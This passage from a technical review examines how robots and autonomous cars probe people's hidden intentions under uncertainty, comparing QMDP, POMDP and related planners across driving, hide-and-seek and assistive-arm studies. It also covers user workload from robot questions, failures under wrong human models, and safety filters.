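Ghose and colleagues also tested the idea against an opponent. A wheeled seeker robot hunts a hider robot, which follows a secret route and dodges when it sees the seeker. Each robot sees only what its forward-facing camera shows. The researchers assumed that a hider's choice depends little on its earlier moves, so they could compute the critical decision points for the whole map in advance.

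The seeker shows itself to make the hider dodge towards a place where the possible routes separate. It then moves out of sight and watches which way the hider goes. It chooses its moves by looking five steps ahead and weighing the hider's distance from the nearest critical decision point against its own distance from the hider.

The researchers simulated 20 episodes per experiment on four maps, each with six to eight possible routes for the hider. On every map, the probing seeker caught the hider sooner on average than both a seeker that explored at random and one that approached the hider whenever it was visible. All three seekers updated a belief about the hider's route. In a real room, where a researcher steered the hider along six routes five times each, the probing seeker took an average of 27 steps to catch the hider, compared with 51 for the approaching seeker and 66 for the random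 one.

Here the gain is in the task itself, since the seeker's goal is to catch the hider. Some of the difference may come from stealth, because the probing seeker also planned to stay out of sight at the critical moment, while the approaching seeker kept coming into view and setting off the hider's evasive move. Neither of the other seekers was a QMDP or most-likely-state planner, so this experiment doesn't compare probing with the shortcuts that assistive robots use.

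### Pedestrians who may step into the road

In *Intention-Aware Motion Planning*, the 2012 study that Javdani and colleagues cited, Bandyopadhyay, Won and colleagues simulated a robot car that meets a pedestrian with an unknown destination. One version of the car used a most-likely-state planner, which acted on the most likely destination, and another followed an approximate POMDP policy. Both updated their beliefs in the same way, so any difference in performance came from how they used those beliefs.

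The researchers adjusted the POMDP's rewards so that both cars took about the same time. They ran 4,500 simulations for each combination of planner, place and noise level, and counted an accident whenever the car came too close to the pedestrian.

| Place | Accidents without noise: most likely goal / POMDP | Accidents with high noise: most likely goal / POMDP |
|---|---|---|
| Zebra crossing | 4.8% / 0% | 2.8% / 2.1% |
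| Lane | 2.5% / 0.3% | 5.8% / 5.0% |
| Open space | 0.8% / 0.02% | 3.0% / 2.7% |
| Narrow street | 1.6% / 0.07% | 4.0% / 3.2% |

The POMDP car had fewer accidents in all 14 settings, including those with intermediate noise. Its advantage was much smaller when movements were noisy, perhaps because more of the accidents were then unavoidable. In the narrow street with high noise, it was also slower, averaging 21.9 seconds instead of 18.4.

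One run at the zebra crossing shows why the POMDP car did better. After five seconds, the belief gave almost equal probability to the pedestrian going straight on and to the pedestrian crossing. The most-likely-state car planned as if the pedestrian would go straight on, and kept its speed. A second later the pedestrian started to cross, and the car could neither stop in time nor get past. The POMDP car had accelerated while the belief was still evenly split, so it was past the pedestrian before there was any danger.

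The POMDP car didn't need to learn anything to choose to accelerate, and a QMDP planner would probably have done the same. Once the car had kept its speed, even a driver who knew the pedestrian's destination could not have prevented the accident, so QMDP's average would have included the penalty. In this run, the gain came from accounting for the less likely destination.

QMDP might fail in a similar example from *Intention-Aware Online POMDP Planning for Autonomous Driving in a Crowd* (Bai, Cai and colleagues, 2015). A car estimates a 51% chance that a pedestrian will stay on the sidewalk, so it accelerates. New evidence lowers the estimate to 35%, and the car brakes too late. If a single step of acceleration made the crash unavoidable, QMDP would count the danger. But if the car could still stop after one step, QMDP might accelerate because it assumes the pedestrian's intention will be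 known by then, and the evidence might take longer to arrive. Avoiding this mistake requires a realistic forecast of what the car will learn, but it doesn't require probing.

Bai and colleagues also ran more than 10,000 simulated trials of a POMDP planner for a robot golf cart. With the planner, the cart had near misses in 0.43% of cases and took 38.6 seconds on average, compared with 1.92% and 48.4 seconds with a simple controller that reacted only to the distance of the nearest pedestrian. The simulated pedestrians replayed recorded movements and did not react to the cart, so the cart could not have improved its results by provoking them. The simple controller was a weak baseline, and the researchers said the gap between POMDP planning and faster, greedier planners still needed study.

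*Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics* (2022) describes a POMDP policy for a car facing a pedestrian who might cross the street. The policy gathered evidence of the pedestrian's intent when it estimated that doing so would be valuable. This doesn't show how much gathering evidence contributed to the policy's performance.

In a second experiment, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues simulated an intersection where the other driver might be distracted, oblivious, impatient or opportunistic. With accurate position readings, the POMDP car did almost as well as a car whose planner was given the driver's type. Planners that assumed the wrong type usually did badly. Identifying the driver's type was therefore valuable, but more elaborate probing could have added little to the POMDP car's performance.

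### Splitting the gain on a freeway

Two freeway studies separate the sources of improvement more fully. In both, a simulated robot car must move from the rightmost lane of a four-lane freeway to the leftmost. The other drivers differ in traits such as preferred speed, following distance and politeness, which the robot can't observe directly.

Sunberg, Ho and Kochenderfer (2017), in *The Value of Inferring the Internal State of Traffic Participants*, first compared a planner that treated everyone as an average driver with one that knew each driver's traits. When the traits were independent of one another and the researchers allowed an average of 0.5 hard-braking events per trip, the planner that knew the traits took half as long to reach the lane, arriving nine seconds sooner.

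They then tried two planners that had to infer the traits. When the traits were independent, POMCP closed about half of this gap, while a most-likely-state planner did little better than assuming that everyone was average. The robot could easily see a driver's speed, but could infer little from it about how the driver would react to the robot. When a single level of aggressiveness determined all of a driver's traits, both planners closed the gap completely, because the robot could work out the other traits from the speed.

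This comparison somewhat favours POMCP, because POMCP ran 2,500 simulated futures per decision and the most-likely-state planner ran 500. It also leaves out QMDP, so it can't separate the benefit of using the whole belief from the benefit of planning for later evidence.

In *Improving Automated Driving through Planning with Human Internal States*, Sunberg and Kochenderfer (2020) added QMDP, replaced the most-likely-state planner with one that used the average of the belief, and replaced POMCP with POMCPOW, a related method that handles continuous observations better. The car now had to reach its lane within a kilometre. They counted a trip as unsafe if any vehicle braked hard or became very slow, and ran 5,000 simulations for each setting. Because all the planners used variants of the same tree search, comparing them one step at a time separates the effect of each change fairly cleanly.

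| Comparison | What it measures | Independent traits | Traits that all follow from aggressiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the belief, against assuming average drivers | Tracking a belief | Usually better | Nearly reaches the upper limit |
| QMDP, against the average of the belief | Using the whole belief | Much better | Little difference |
| POMCPOW, against QMDP | Planning with uncertainty that lasts | Much better | Little difference |
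| Knowing the traits, against POMCPOW | What remains to be gained | Large gap | Almost no gap |

When drivers' traits are correlated, nearly all the gain comes from tracking a belief about them, and a planner that uses a single estimate is good enough. When the traits are independent, it also helps to use the whole belief and to plan for uncertainty that will remain after the next step. Across the study, POMCPOW typically halved the rate of unsafe situations or raised the success rate by half, compared with planners that didn't track the traits. Most of the published improvement over those planners is therefore not evidence about QMDP.

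POMCPOW's lead over QMDP doesn't measure the benefit of probing either. Sunberg and Kochenderfer explain that QMDP often performed about as well because the car did not have to sacrifice performance to gather information. QMDP assumes that uncertainty ends after one step, which is only 0.75 seconds in these simulations. Planning for longer uncertainty gives the car a reason to leave more room, even if none of its actions would make the other drivers reveal more.

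To isolate the effect of probing, researchers would need to compare POMCPOW with a planner that expects evidence to arrive gradually but assumes its own driving doesn't affect that evidence. Neither freeway study included such a planner. Hu and Fisac's overtaking trials don't isolate the effect either, because their scenario tree without learning also left out the evidence the robot would have received without probing.

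## Whether people accept probing and whether it survives a wrong human model

Most of the measured gains from probing come from simulations, where the simulated people never get annoyed and usually react much as the planner's human model predicts. Real people may dislike a robot that tests them and may react for reasons the model leaves out.

### The evidence that people dislike questions

In 2015, Javdani and colleagues wrote that treating the user as an oracle "would likely be frustrating". In 2017, Javdani and colleagues cited two works for the claim that it is frustrating, but neither of those works tested an assistive arm.

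Guillory and Bilmes (2011), in *Simultaneous Learning and Covering with Adversarial Noise*, built a website that recommends films. It asks questions, such as whether the user wants a comedy, and picks from about 11,000 titles. They compared three versions and received 59 survey responses. The strict version drops a title as soon as one answer counts against it. The tolerant version drops a title only after two answers count against it, so one mistaken answer alone doesn't rule it out. The early version is also tolerant, but often recommends a few titles first and asks more questions afterwards.

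| Average agreement (out of 5) | Strict | Tolerant | Early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful for finding things to watch | 3.86 | 3.52 | 3.05 |
| Questions were easy to answer | 4.14 | 4.00 | 4.05 |
| Asked the right number of questions | 3.44 | 2.83 | 2.90 |

People found the questions easy in every version. Several thought the tolerant version asked too many, and one found them repetitive. But the early version got the lowest usefulness score, mainly because it gave people poor recommendations too soon. Critics of the shortcuts worry about the same problem, acting on too little information. All three versions asked questions, so the study can't show whether people would have preferred a site that only observed them.

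The other work, *Power to the People* (Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, 2014), is a review whose passage on oracles is based on the film website and on an experiment in which people taught a robot. According to the review, participants found the robot's constant questions annoying, and some said they had stopped paying attention to what they were teaching.

The original report of that experiment, *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners* (Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz, 2010), is more favourable to questions. In the experiment, 24 people taught a robot called Simon simple concepts, such as a "house" made of a pink triangle on top of a square. Each person taught four sessions. Simon asked nothing in one, asked after every labelled example in another, asked only at certain moments in a third, and asked only when invited in the last. People rated all three versions that asked questions as more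 enjoyable to teach than the silent one. They also overestimated what the silent version had learned, and only six of the 24 taught it a concept exactly.

Some participants felt bombarded when Simon asked a question after every example, and they felt least in control in that session. They still rated control as roughly equal, at 4.46 on a scale from 1 (the teacher had complete control) to 7 (the robot did). When they had to choose between the two more restrained robots, two-thirds preferred the one that waited for an invitation to ask.

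Everyone taught the silent robot first, so practice may explain part of the preference for questions. Teaching was also the participants' whole task, and the questions helped them do it, whereas someone trying to eat lunch might be less patient with them. The experiment supports the claim that people object to a constant stream of questions and to having no say in when they come. This is narrower than the claim Javdani and colleagues drew from the literature.

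### The workload of helping a robot

*To Ask or Not To Ask* (Banerjee, Jenamani and colleagues, 2024) measured the workload people experience when a feeding robot asks them for help with unfamiliar food. In an online study, participants answered simulated robot questions every minute or two, sometimes while doing another task, and rated their workload after each question. The participants were 14 people with mobility limitations, three occupational therapists who simulated such limitations, and 89 people without them. On a combined score, workload averaged 0.40 for the people with real or simulated limitations and 0.36 for the rest, a small but statistically significant difference.

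The researchers used these ratings to predict the workload of the next question from its difficulty, the type of answer it needed, what else the person was doing and which questions had come before. The robot asks only if

G > w · predicted workload

where G measures how much better its second-best way of picking up the food might turn out to be than its apparent best, and w is a weight. A fixed penalty per question, like the one in Whitney and colleagues' object-fetching robot, cannot capture the effect of earlier questions.

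In a study with 19 people, one of whom had multiple sclerosis, this robot picked up food 26% more successfully than one that never asked and raised workload 47% less than one that always asked. In simulation, however, its performance depended on whose workload it predicted. With predictions based on people without limitations, its average task reward was 0.67, close to the 0.73 for always asking. With predictions based on people with real or simulated limitations, it asked less and its reward fell to 0.34, barely above the 0.29 for never asking. People with limitations, who most need the robot, may therefore benefit least from its questions.

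*Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) studies a robot that explores tunnel-like spaces while a remote operator supervises it. A simple rule alerts the operator when the robot has moved less than 4 cm in 12 seconds or explored nothing new for 10 seconds. The researchers compared this rule with a policy trained on 134 simulated missions to predict how much progress the robot would make alone and how much it would make with the operator's help. In a user study with a physical robot, the learned policy made exploration more efficient and reduced the operators' workload compared with the simple rule.

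The training objective did not include workload. An alert that led to useful help earned between 6 and 11 points, and ordinary progress earned 1. The policy lost a point if the help achieved nothing, or if nobody responded and the robot started moving by itself. The lower workload seems to have come from avoiding pointless alerts. This fits Cakmak and colleagues' finding that when the robot chose when to ask questions, most of the questions people declined were uninformative.

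Low effort is not always a good sign, however. According to *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery* (2026), which evaluated people who carried out a robot's requests for help, a short trial with few actions may mean that the person failed early. Novices reported higher average workload on all four scales shown.

### A question, a probe and a wrong cup

A question interrupts the person, but it makes clear what information the robot needs. An arm that moves towards a cup as a test doesn't require an answer, and the person may not even notice. If they do, they may think the robot has misunderstood them. They then have to steer against it, which is the kind of effort the arm is supposed to save. A wrong delivery takes longest to undo. In Dragan and Srinivasa's study, wrong predictions added about 30 seconds to a task.

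The two-cup example shows how much annoyance a probe can cause and still be worthwhile. Let r be the penalty for a wrong cup, p the robot's confidence in the likelier cup, and q the probability that the person's reaction points to the right one. If q is greater than p, then

value of one reaction = r · (q − p)

If the robot has a 60% chance of choosing the right cup without the probe (p) and a 90% chance with it (q), the probe is worthwhile if the person minds it less than 30% as much as getting the wrong cup. If p is 80% and q is still 90%, the limit falls to 10%. How much the person minds the probe includes the delay, effort and irritation it causes.

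None of these studies compares all three burdens or reports how people feel about an arm that moves to test them. The closest evidence is from Nikolaidis and colleagues, whose robot openly disagreed with users about which bottle to take. Users trusted it about as much as a robot that simply helped. But it was trying to change their minds to get a better result, and people may accept that more readily than being tested.

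### How a wrong model turns a reaction into confident error

Suppose the arm starts with a 60% belief that the person wants cup A, and moves towards it. Under its human model, someone who wants A lets the arm continue 90% of the time, and someone who wants B objects 90% of the time. But suppose half the people who want B never object, perhaps because they are polite or think the arm is only clearing a path and will turn later. The other half behave as the model predicts.

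If the person doesn't object, the arm updates its belief correctly according to its model but gets the wrong answer. Repeating the probe makes the error worse.

| Moves towards A without an objection | Robot's belief in A | True probability of A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.1% | 71.1% |
| 2 | 99.2% | 70.6% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 68.6% |

The belief keeps rising because the model treats each silence as new evidence. But a person who let the first move pass out of politeness will let the third pass too, so the later silences add almost no information. The arm now fetches the wrong cup 28% of the time instead of 10%, so a single probe lowers the expected loss from 4.0 to 3.8 instead of 2.0.

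A planner that never probes can make the same mistake. If a most-likely-state planner sets off for A and interprets silence with the same model, its belief also reaches 99.9%. But the probing planner relies on the model twice, once to choose the action and once to interpret the reaction. It looks for actions that should draw very different reactions from people with different goals. If the model exaggerates that difference for an unusual manoeuvre, the planner will favour the manoeuvre because of the error.

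### When the hidden state changes

The robot's belief can also become wrong when the person changes their mind. Javdani and colleagues assume that the person's goal stays fixed and that the assistance doesn't influence it. Suppose the arm's confidence in A has reached 99.9% when the person switches to B and starts to object. Each objection divides the odds in favour of A by nine, so the person has to object four times before the robot's estimate favours B.

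An engineer can fix this by building into the model a small chance that the goal changes at each step. With a 5% chance, two objections are enough. But the belief then drifts slowly back towards uncertainty whenever the person provides no evidence, so a planner that gets a fixed bonus per bit of information might go on probing forever.

The probe itself may also change a person's goal. Someone who sees the arm moving towards A may decide that A will do. Fetching A is then no longer a mistake, but the robot has not learned what the person originally wanted. If it saves the result as a lasting preference, it will start the next meal with a biased belief.

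### A search for situations where QMDP fails

*A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (Fontaine and Nikolaidis, 2020) showed that a passive planner can become confident in a wrong estimate of the person even when that person steers almost perfectly. The tests ran a public implementation of Javdani and colleagues' QMDP system with a simulated arm, two or three bottles and a simulated user.

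Fontaine and Nikolaidis looked for many different failures rather than only the worst one, since a user who always steers the wrong way will defeat any assistant. Their search method, MAP-Elites, sorts scenarios into a grid. In one version, the axes were the distance between the bottles and how far the user strayed from a straight path. The method keeps the slowest scenario found for each square, makes small random changes to it, and saves the result if it is slower than the one already in its square or if that square is empty. After 10,000 simulations with two bottles, it had filled 63% of the grid, compared with 48% for random sampling.

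Unsurprisingly, the arm sometimes went to the wrong bottle when the bottles were close together and the user steered erratically. But it also failed when one bottle stood directly behind the other and the user steered almost straight to the far one. The arm stopped at the near bottle and stayed there until the ten-second limit expired.

The trouble starts because the route to the far bottle passes the near one, and the system's cost per cycle falls as the hand gets close to the target bottle. Suppose the full cost is 0.1 per cycle and falls steadily to zero over the last 10 cm. When the hand is 2 cm from the near bottle and 12 cm from the far one, staying still has a cost of 0.1 per cycle if the person wants the far bottle, but only 0.02 if they want the near one. An idle joystick therefore counts as evidence for the near bottle. After 50 cycles, or one second, the difference adds up to 4,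 which shifts the odds by a factor of about 55. A belief that was evenly split is now 98% in favour of the wrong bottle.

The user is still steering at that moment, but weakly. In pilot studies, Fontaine and Nikolaidis noticed that people push hard to correct the robot and then ease off as it takes over. They programmed the simulated user to steer from one waypoint to the next, pushing less as the hand approached each one. Near a waypoint, the push towards the far bottle became so small that the robot's pull towards the near one cancelled it. The hand stopped, so it never got far enough from the waypoint for the user to push harder.

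A real person could free the arm by pushing the joystick as far as it would go, though Fontaine and Nikolaidis point out that the person would have to "fight" the robot. They reproduced some of the failures on a real arm with joystick input. The grid doesn't show how common such failures are, because it keeps only the slowest scenario in each square.

When Fontaine and Nikolaidis removed the part of the cost function that decreases near a bottle, the arm reached the right bottle. But that part also lets people adjust their grasp. They suggest starting the decrease closer to each bottle when the bottles are close together. They also suggest allowing for a change of goal, or penalising actions that would make the robot extremely confident in one goal. This penalty is the opposite of the bonus that Sadigh and colleagues' car gets for becoming more certain.

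Predict-then-act also caused collisions in the same kind of search. When the user steered around one side of an obstacle and the robot planned to go around the other, blending the two commands, each safe on its own, drove the arm into the obstacle. The QMDP system avoided such collisions.

### Filters that override a dangerous probe

A safety filter, or shield, can limit the physical harm that a wrong human model causes. It lets the planner control the robot until a dangerous event is imminent, then replaces the plan with a safe fallback such as braking. With this filter, a probing car could edge towards another driver without relying entirely on its prediction that the driver will make room.

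A planner that doesn't account for its safety filter may keep choosing plans that the filter interrupts. *SHARP* (Hu, Nakamura and Fisac, 2021) presents a planner that accounts for possible interventions. In simulated driving with recorded human trajectories, it outperformed a planner that ignored the filter. Both planners inferred people's intent in the same way, so the improvement didn't come from a better human model.

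The robot also has to interpret a person's reaction correctly when the filter has altered a probe. In the earlier driving example, an attentive driver brakes by 0.8 units for each unit the robot car intrudes into the lane, and a distracted driver brakes by 0.2. Suppose the robot plans to intrude by one unit but the filter stops it halfway. An attentive driver then brakes by 0.4. If the belief update still assumes the full intrusion, 0.4 is closer to the 0.2 predicted for a distracted driver than to the 0.8 predicted for an attentive one, so the robot wrongly infers that the driver is distracted. The update has to use the car's actual movement, and the planner should use a lower estimate of the information gained from a probe that the filter is likely to cut short.

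Filters of this kind are designed to prevent physical danger. They would not stop an arm from gently delivering the wrong cup.

### Models that estimate their own reliability

A robot can also learn how reliable its human model is. Fontaine and Nikolaidis used a version of the usual model in which the probability of an action is proportional to exp(−β · cost). The person's inputs are random when β is zero and almost perfect when β is high. The researchers estimated β from the simulated user's inputs to classify scenarios in which they already knew the goal. An assistant could estimate β together with the goal and give less weight to each input when β appears to be low.

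Suppose the arm thinks a person is equally likely to be reliable, meaning their reactions point to the right cup 90% of the time, or unreliable, meaning their reactions are no better than chance. It probes twice, and the reactions point to different cups. A reliable person would produce that sequence 9% of the time and an unreliable one 25% of the time, so the probability that this person is reliable falls from 50% to 26%. The arm still gives cup A a 60% chance of being the right one, but it now expects the next reaction to be right only 61% of the time. Another probe would be worth about 0.06 and carry a penalty of 1, so the arm should stop probing. With the fixed 90% model, it would probe again.

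This works for people whose reactions are inconsistent, but it fails for a polite person who never objects. A reliable person who wants A would usually stay silent three times in a row, so three silences raise the estimated probability that the person is reliable to 78%. The robot becomes more confident in its model just when the model is wrong. To detect the problem, the model would need to include deference as a possible trait, much as Nikolaidis and colleagues included adaptability. The robot could also use a different kind of evidence, such as the answer to a spoken question.

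### Probes that also do useful work

A robot that misreads a person's reaction to a probe loses less if the probe was worth making anyway. In one of Hu and Fisac's overtaking trials, the planner with an entropy bonus reduced its uncertainty early but missed a more efficient route past the driver on the right. The implicit dual controller probed by driving along the centre of the road, which left it room to manoeuvre even if it had misjudged the driver.

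The same is true of the arm and the polite person. Suppose 0.8 of the probe's penalty of 1 comes from movement the arm would have to make for either cup. The probe then adds only 0.2, and the total expected penalty falls from 3.8 to 3.0, compared with 4.0 for fetching A immediately. The arm still brings the wrong cup 28% of the time.
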